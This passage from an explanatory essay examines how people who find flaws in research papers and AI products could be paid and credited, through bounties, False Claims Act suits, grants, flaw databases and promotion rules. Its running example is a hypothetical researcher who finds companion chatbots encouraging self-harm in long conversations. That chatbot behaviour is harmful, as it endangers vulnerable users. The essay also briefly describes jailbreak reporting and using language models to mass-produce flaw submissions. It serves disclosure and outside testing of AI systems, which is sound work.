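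Behavioral flaws could bring a similar flood of submissions, because one language model can simulate a thousand lonely users overnight and another can pick out the worst replies. Any company that opens a bounty for such flaws should limit the number of submissions per person and ask for a short summary in the finder's own words. Curl, which no longer pays finders, already asks for such a summary in its disclosure policy.

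### How Sholto David received $2.625 million

Bounties depend on a company's willingness to pay, but the False Claims Act can make an unwilling institution pay. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act’s Whistleblower Provisions* explains that this US law prohibits false claims for federal funds and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* lawsuit.

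Sholto David, a sleuth, used the law against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, where he had never worked. In late 2023, he was writing blog posts about suspect images in papers by a surgeon in New York. He followed coauthors' names from paper to paper until he reached researchers at Dana-Farber. In January 2024, he published a post about suspect images in dozens of their papers, some by the institute's senior leaders. Dana-Farber soon asked journals to retract six papers and correct dozens more.

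A sleuth's work would normally have ended there, but in April 2024 David filed a lawsuit that covered 95 studies and connected some of them to federal grants, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million*. The court kept the complaint secret while the Justice Department investigated. Dana-Farber received credit for cooperating, which included volunteering further allegations.

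The case settled in December 2025 for $15 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that its researchers had used six grants from the National Institutes of Health for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that their supervisor had not provided enough oversight. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a flawed paper without disclosing its problems. The government's fraud claims remain allegations, because no court ruled on them.

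David received 17.5% of the settlement, or $2,625,000. One of his lawyers, Eugenie Reich, told Retraction Watch that most of the evidence had been public for a long time. David contributed by finding the pattern and tracing the money behind it. A grant application that relies on a duplicated picture of a mouse may be a false claim for federal funds, although the picture itself is not.

The case took 20 months, which lawyers in the field consider fast. Separately, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case over research data. Joseph Thomas, a former lab technician there, received $33.8 million of that, or 30%, the most the law allows. Like Thomas, most people who win such awards have worked for the institution they sue. David is a rare example of someone who won an award using published papers.

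### Public evidence and the constitutional challenge

Earlier public disclosure can block an outsider's qui tam case more easily than an insider's. A court must normally dismiss a qui tam case if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report or certain federal proceedings. The rule stops people from copying a newspaper article into a complaint to claim a reward. The two main exceptions are when the government opposes dismissal and when the person suing qualifies as an *original source*. One way to qualify is to give the government independent knowledge that materially adds to what is already public.

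David had published his findings three months before he sued, and newspapers had covered them, so Dana-Farber could have argued that the rule barred his case. David could have answered that the public discussion concerned images, whereas his complaint connected those images to grants. The settlement left that question undecided. A finder considering such a lawsuit should therefore see a lawyer before posting anything.

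This advice conflicts with the reasons for publishing quickly. The law also requires the person suing to keep the complaint secret while the government investigates, which can take years. Secrecy does little harm when the complaint is about old grant money, but when it is about a chatbot people use every night, secrecy could leave them unaware of the danger.

The qui tam system may not survive. Its opponents argue that the Constitution gives the president and properly appointed officials the power to enforce federal law, not private citizens who want a reward. A federal judge in Florida accepted part of this argument in *Zafirov*. On September 1, 2026, the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that qui tam does not violate the Appointments Clause. But Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that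 the court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the lower court.

Challenges are also pending before the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. In 2023, three Supreme Court justices said there are "substantial arguments" against the system. If the challenges succeed, the government could still sue dishonest institutions itself, but someone like David would lose the right to sue for a share.

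### Why most AI flaws don't qualify

A finder can use the False Claims Act only if someone made a false claim that affected federal money, and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The companion-chatbot users pay for their own subscriptions, so the university researcher has no case, however serious the flaw.

The answer could change if the government were the customer. Suppose a company sold a federal agency a chatbot for use with veterans and certified that the chatbot had passed a suicide-safety test, although its staff knew it had failed. The researcher's transcripts could help prove that the chatbot was unsafe, but they wouldn't show what the staff knew, so an employee would still be in a much better position to sue.

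Legislators could extend the idea beyond public money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people whose information leads to a large case 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and an outsider's analysis of public information can qualify. A state that fines companion-chatbot companies for encouraging self-harm could share the fine with the person who found the flaw. The finder should have to report promptly, so that nobody profits by waiting for more people to get hurt, and a public warning shouldn't cancel the reward.

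### Grants and the argument over who should pay

Only grants and salaries pay for tests that find nothing. This makes them the best way to fund testing for behavioral flaws, where a careful team may run hundreds of conversations to show that a harmful reply is rare. They also free the finder from a company's limits on what can be tested and its conditions on publication.

People who expose academic misconduct have seldom had funding for their work. Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin who works with a group that exposes plagiarized doctorates, told Times Higher Education in 2023 that funding for research into misconduct is extremely hard to get. Emilia Şercan, a Romanian journalist and academic who has exposed plagiarism by two prime ministers and several other ministers, had never received a grant for this work, only modest pay for her articles.

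Organizations have received more funding than individuals. The MacArthur Foundation gave Retraction Watch $400,000 to create its database of retracted papers, which the nonprofit Crossref acquired for $175,000 in 2023. In 2025, Retraction Watch's parent organization announced a $900,000 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to look for flawed studies that affect medical guidelines. These grants pay for databases and staff, which may be more useful than small payments to volunteers, but sleuths who work alone receive none of the money.

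Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for better research funding, suggests spending 0.1% of US federal research budgets on detecting fraud, auditing data at random and repeating studies. The government spends very roughly $200 billion a year on research and development, so this would come to about $200 million a year, far more than sleuths have ever had. The psychologist Brian Nosek also supports public money for this work, and compares funding research without verifying it to building on sand.

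Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, agrees that research funders have a role but doesn't want them to carry the whole cost. He points out that commercial publishers profit from papers but pay neither the peer reviewers who miss errors nor the sleuths who catch them. Nosek would have funders, publishers and industry contribute to a common fund. Oransky adds that such a fund could also cover investigators who make honest mistakes. That could be expensive. Data Colada's lawyers estimated that its defense might cost $600,000.

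Oransky's argument applies with more force to AI companies, which sell the product and benefit from free testing. They have made some contributions. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in announcing an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, partly to help independent researchers evaluate advanced models. OpenAI has also offered researchers up to $1,000 of free use of its models, though this doesn't pay them for their work.

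A common fund with an independent board, like the one proposed for invited evaluators, could also make small grants to finders who have no contract with a company. The board would need to guard against applicants who promise a lot and deliver little, so it could pay half the money at the start and half when the finder publishes the results, including results that favor the company. It should also keep some money for people who have already found a flaw, because those who find one by accident could not have applied in advance.

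### What the university researcher could earn

The researcher should look into bounties before sending the first report on January 4, because 0DIN rejects flaws that a finder has already reported. 0DIN would answer an abstract within three business days. But if it offered a contract, the researcher would have to keep the details secret until 0DIN decided that the flaw no longer seriously affected mainstream models. That could rule out the public warning planned for January 18. If 0DIN treated the flaw as a jailbreak, the list price would be $500 to $1,000, which is very little in return for giving up the warning.

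If one of the three companies is OpenAI, its case-by-case rule gives the researcher a better chance of a reward. The researcher could include a specific fix in the report, such as rerunning the self-harm check on the whole conversation every ten messages, and ask in writing whether accepting a reward would restrict publication.

A small grant would fit the work best. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the 120 hours in the earlier example would cost a funder $6,000. The researcher could use the money to repeat the tests after each company changes its model, which no bounty in the table pays for.

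## Giving finders career credit

A grant could pay for a university researcher's hours without helping much at the next promotion. Oransky and Allison (2025), in *Data sleuths' work is thankless. They must get credit for retractions*, point out that universities prize citation counts when they hire and promote. Papers and grants count too. Getting someone else's paper retracted or someone else's product fixed doesn't add to the finder's own list of publications, and it takes time away from research the finder could publish.

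Fabricating data can bring career rewards far beyond what someone could expect from spending the same years exposing it. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes a researcher, Ziani, on what a tenured business school post brings: a six-figure salary, complete job security, flexible work and social status. Ziani argues that fabricating data makes such a post much easier to get.

### What sleuthing does to a career

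Mu Yang's paid job is running a laboratory at Columbia that studies mouse behavior. She also spends up to 30 hours a week on sleuthing. She had a lead role in the case of Eliezer Masliah, who headed the neuroscience division of the US National Institute on Aging until the National Institutes of Health found in 2024 that he had committed misconduct. She also showed that the same graph had appeared in 72 papers, each supposedly about a different study.

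None of this is research in behavioral neuroscience, the field in which a university would normally judge her. Yang told Grove that she knows little about the chemistry in many of the papers she checks, and that she often just clicks on an image and enlarges it. A promotion committee could use that to dismiss the work, although simple methods are part of the reason one person can check so many papers. Grove doesn't report whether Columbia gives her credit for the work, but others do. SSP's *Mu Yang*, a speaker biography from the Society for Scholarly Publishing, mentions more than 180 retractions (an earlier total) right after her job title.

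Other sleuths have had different careers. Ryan's *The super sleuths trying to stop shoddy science* reports that Sholto David made *TIME*'s list of rising stars in 2024. He has posted more than 6,000 comments on PubPeer. He works in a laboratory at a biotech firm in Oxford and would like a research job, but he told Grove he has accepted that he won't write a paper for *Nature*. Reese Richardson studies scientific fraud as a research fellow at Northwestern University, so his sleuthing and his research overlap. Dorothy Bishop was already an established psychologist when sleuthing gave her what Retraction Watch's *Meet the scientific sleuths* (2018) calls "a second career". Kevin Patrick, profiled in *The Rise of the Science Sleuths*, is a financial adviser near Seattle, so he doesn't need a university's approval.

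These cases can't show that sleuthing helped or harmed anyone's career. David might not have found a research job anyway, and people who gave up sleuthing to protect their careers seldom appear in magazine profiles. But most of the sleuths who persist seem to have a secure job, an income from elsewhere or a post that includes sleuthing, and junior academics often have none of these.

Critics can also use sleuths' lack of career success against them. Commenters have accused David of jealousy, and one sleuth complained that people call them "failed scientists". If universities rewarded the work, that insult would be less convincing.

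### How security researchers build a record

In software security, finders earn several kinds of credit that an employer can look up. A vulnerability may receive a CVE number, and the public record can name the person who found it. Companies often thank finders by name in their security advisories. Bug bounty platforms award points and rank participants, and finders present their best work at conferences.

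A record of finding security flaws helps people get jobs because security employers need that skill. Someone who can break into one company's software can probably find weaknesses in another's. Universities have less reason to hire someone for finding errors in other people's papers, so a numbered list of retractions wouldn't necessarily help as much.

Bug hunters rank reputation low among the benefits of their work. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their participation. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the resulting factors and interviewed 24 people. The ten benefits, from highest to lowest rated, were money, learning, enjoyment, legal safe harbor, flexible work, career opportunities, community, altruism, reputation, and non-cash rewards such as merchandise.

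The study gives each benefit a score based on how often hunters rated it above the others. For any two benefits, the first one's score divided by the sum of both scores estimates the chance that a hunter prefers the first. Money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would prefer money to reputation about 80% of the time. Career opportunities scored 0.091, so a hunter would prefer them to reputation about 65% of the time.

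Reputation may still matter because it helps hunters get other things. Nine interviewees said that companies don't take hunters seriously unless they have a reputation, and five said that a good reputation brings invitations to private bounty programs. Hunters ranked those invitations fourth among 13 features of bounty platforms.

The ranking may not hold for academics. Of the 159 bug hunters who rated the factors, 124 were under 30 and only 19 had a master's, doctoral or professional degree. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of them from people who already had a public bug report, so they may have taken some recognition for granted. A researcher whose employer formally reviews their achievements every few years has more reason to care about credit.

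### Options for AI

| Option | Who must act | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Citable flaw records | Public databases | Other researchers cite the records, and finders use them in job applications |
| Named credit | AI companies | Most fixes that outsiders prompted name the finder or state that the finder declined |
| Critique tracks | Conference organizers | People who cite a flawed paper also cite its critique |
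| Prizes | Funders, companies and scientific societies | Little-known people win, and later checks support their findings |
| Paid posts | Universities and funders | People keep their posts after criticizing a powerful institution |
| Promotion criteria | Universities | Committees rate a candidate higher for confirmed flaws |

**Citable flaw records.** *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes giving each AI vulnerability an "AI-CVE ID" and recording the model, the type of weakness, its cause and impact. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw more broadly, as any unexpected model behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design", which would surely include a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

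NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, argues against assigning CVE numbers to models. When a model leaks its training data, for example, NVIDIA says the model is behaving as expected and the surrounding system needs the protection. NVIDIA has an interest in this view, but it is reasonable for security teams, who need a CVE number to refer to something they can patch. The objection matters less for credit, because a citation only has to identify what somebody found.

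The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already publishes records, so this option partly exists. AVID has added a tool that turns a web link into a structured report. Easier reporting will produce more records, but a record alone won't show that the finding is correct. Each record should therefore state whether another team has reproduced the result and whether the developer has confirmed it.

Records could also reduce careless publication. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A database could list a finding without its details, as Project Zero does, so finders could prove they were first.

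**Named credit.** Journals differ on whether to name the people whose work leads to a retraction. Allison, a dean at Indiana University, asked Springer Nature to name his team in a retraction notice that its work had prompted. An editor refused, writing that "by policy, we do not mention how the case came to us". But dozens of notices in Elsevier journals name Elisabeth Bik, so a large publisher can give this kind of credit.

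An AI company could name finders in the notice of a fix or in a *system card*, the safety report that developers publish with a model. One sentence would be enough: "We changed how the model handles long conversations about self-harm after a report from this researcher." OpenAI listed an outside consultant as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, so companies can do this at least for people they invite. Crediting uninvited finders is harder because it means admitting that the company missed something. Springer Nature acknowledged to investors that retractions can harm its reputation, and AI companies have the same worry. Developers also change models without announcing it, and then there is no notice to put a name in.

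**Critique tracks.** Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which rarely correct or retract papers. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. In one example, a researcher found that a study had made a new training method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned alternative. He posted this on Twitter but never published it because he thought the field wouldn't value the publication. In another example, a published critique of a well-known paper received only 2% as many citations as the original.

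Reviewers for the proposed track would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. The review and the chance to respond matter because critics make mistakes too. One team that challenged a defense against attacks on AI models later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

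Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of them wrote critiques that the paper cites. They would benefit from the track, but they also know firsthand how reviewers treat such work.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published the proposal in 2025 but adopted a narrower measure. In May 2026, it announced an official track for reproducibility studies, which test whether published results hold up. In *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS acknowledges that the field doesn't reward such studies because it prefers novelty, and promises to value failed reproductions as much as successful ones. The track grew out of a challenge that began in 2018, so the proposal may not have influenced it.

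NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the reproducibility track as an experiment. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first. Authors then get a place at the conference, but their papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so some promotion committees may value them less than NeurIPS publications. A critique that accepts a paper's numbers but rejects its assumptions could also fall outside the track. RecSys has moved further from general criticism, and its *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* dropped "reflective" papers for 2026.

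The NeurIPS track may not help the university researcher either, because it covers claims in papers from leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025, and the researcher found a flaw in three products. The conference's separate track on evaluations and datasets looks like a better match.

**Prizes.** The AI company Hugging Face ran a contest in 2026 to reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference. It offered $4,000 in free computing for the best work and gave 750 participants computing credit to get started. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people using AI coding agents checked claims from 2,226 papers in 19 days. They found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers and fully reproduced 266.

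The contest suggests that small rewards can attract people to routine checking, including checks that confirm a paper. The prizes came to about 59 cents for each of the 6,816 reports, so most participants must have had other reasons to join. But software judged the results, and teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers, so a committee should not treat an entry as proof that a paper is wrong. Prizes also help only the winners, which makes them a poor basis for a career.

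**Paid posts.** A few people, such as Richardson, already do this work for a living, and the European Research Council is spending €8 million over six years on a project about why science fails to correct itself. David worries that paying sleuths would impose academia's "failed and stodgy structures" on a field that has done well without them. His worry is reasonable if institutions choose what the sleuths examine. A university could instead offer five-year posts in which the holder chooses the targets and outside experts decide on renewal.

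AI companies could hire finders too, as software companies do. But the prospect of a job creates the same conflict of interest for finders as for invited evaluators, so AI companies shouldn't be the only employers.

There is little public evidence that universities give credit in promotion decisions for prompting retractions or finding AI flaws. A university could start by adding a section to the promotion file for errors the candidate has found in other people's work or products. Candidates would submit up to five cases, each with the evidence, the response and an assessment by an independent expert. The limit would encourage them to choose careful work over a long list.

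The university could cheaply test the new section of the form before adopting it. It could give committee members invented files that are identical except that half, chosen at random, list a confirmed flaw the candidate found. If listing the flaw made no difference to the ratings, the new section probably wouldn't be enough.

### How credit can go wrong

Credit tends to go to striking findings. The track proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues would reward critiques partly for the influence of the paper they criticize, so someone who carefully confirmed 50 ordinary papers would get little credit. AI safety needs those routine checks, particularly after a developer changes a model. Universities and prize committees could give credit for a test planned in advance, whatever it finds.

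Finders may also exaggerate. Sixteen of the 24 hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues had disagreed with a company's assessment of a bug, usually over whether it was valid, how severe it was or whether someone had already reported it. Finders would have another reason to overstate severity if a promotion depended on the severity label, and companies have a reason to understate it. For behavioral flaws, a committee should instead look at the measured rate, such as "encouraged self-harm in 9 of 40 conversations", because it is harder to inflate than a label like "critical".

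Raw counts are misleading for other reasons. Grove describes "tortured phrases", odd wordings such as "fluffy rationale" for "fuzzy logic" that suggest a paper is fake. Some publishers have retracted 90% of the papers containing them and others only a tiny percentage, so two equally good sleuths could have very different retraction totals. AI also makes it easier to accumulate vulnerability numbers (CVEs), so a long list of them may soon reflect a finder's software more than the finder's skill. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign numbers to the flaws they find at scale, provided that humans validate the flaws.

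Anonymous finders are the hardest to reward. David used a pseudonym for his PubPeer comments about Dana-Farber, and a junior researcher may have stronger reasons to do so. A reader who commented on Oransky and Allison's article suggested that a retraction notice should at least make clear that the journal's staff didn't discover the problem. A flaw database could go further by keeping the finder's name private and confirming it to a promotion committee on request. Finders could then claim credit years later, from a safer job, although a leak or court order could still expose their names.

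### What the researcher can put in a promotion file

The researcher's best claim to credit is the full paper due on February 18, because the university already has a way to count papers. If the researcher deposits the transcripts and test script in a public archive the same day, other teams could cite them when they repeat the tests. In the first report to each company, on January 4, the researcher could give the name to use in any fix notice or ask not to be named.

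Before then, the researcher should ask the head of department how the university would treat the work. If only the paper counts, the researcher can still finish this project but may want to wait for a permanent post before spending 30 hours a week on the next one.
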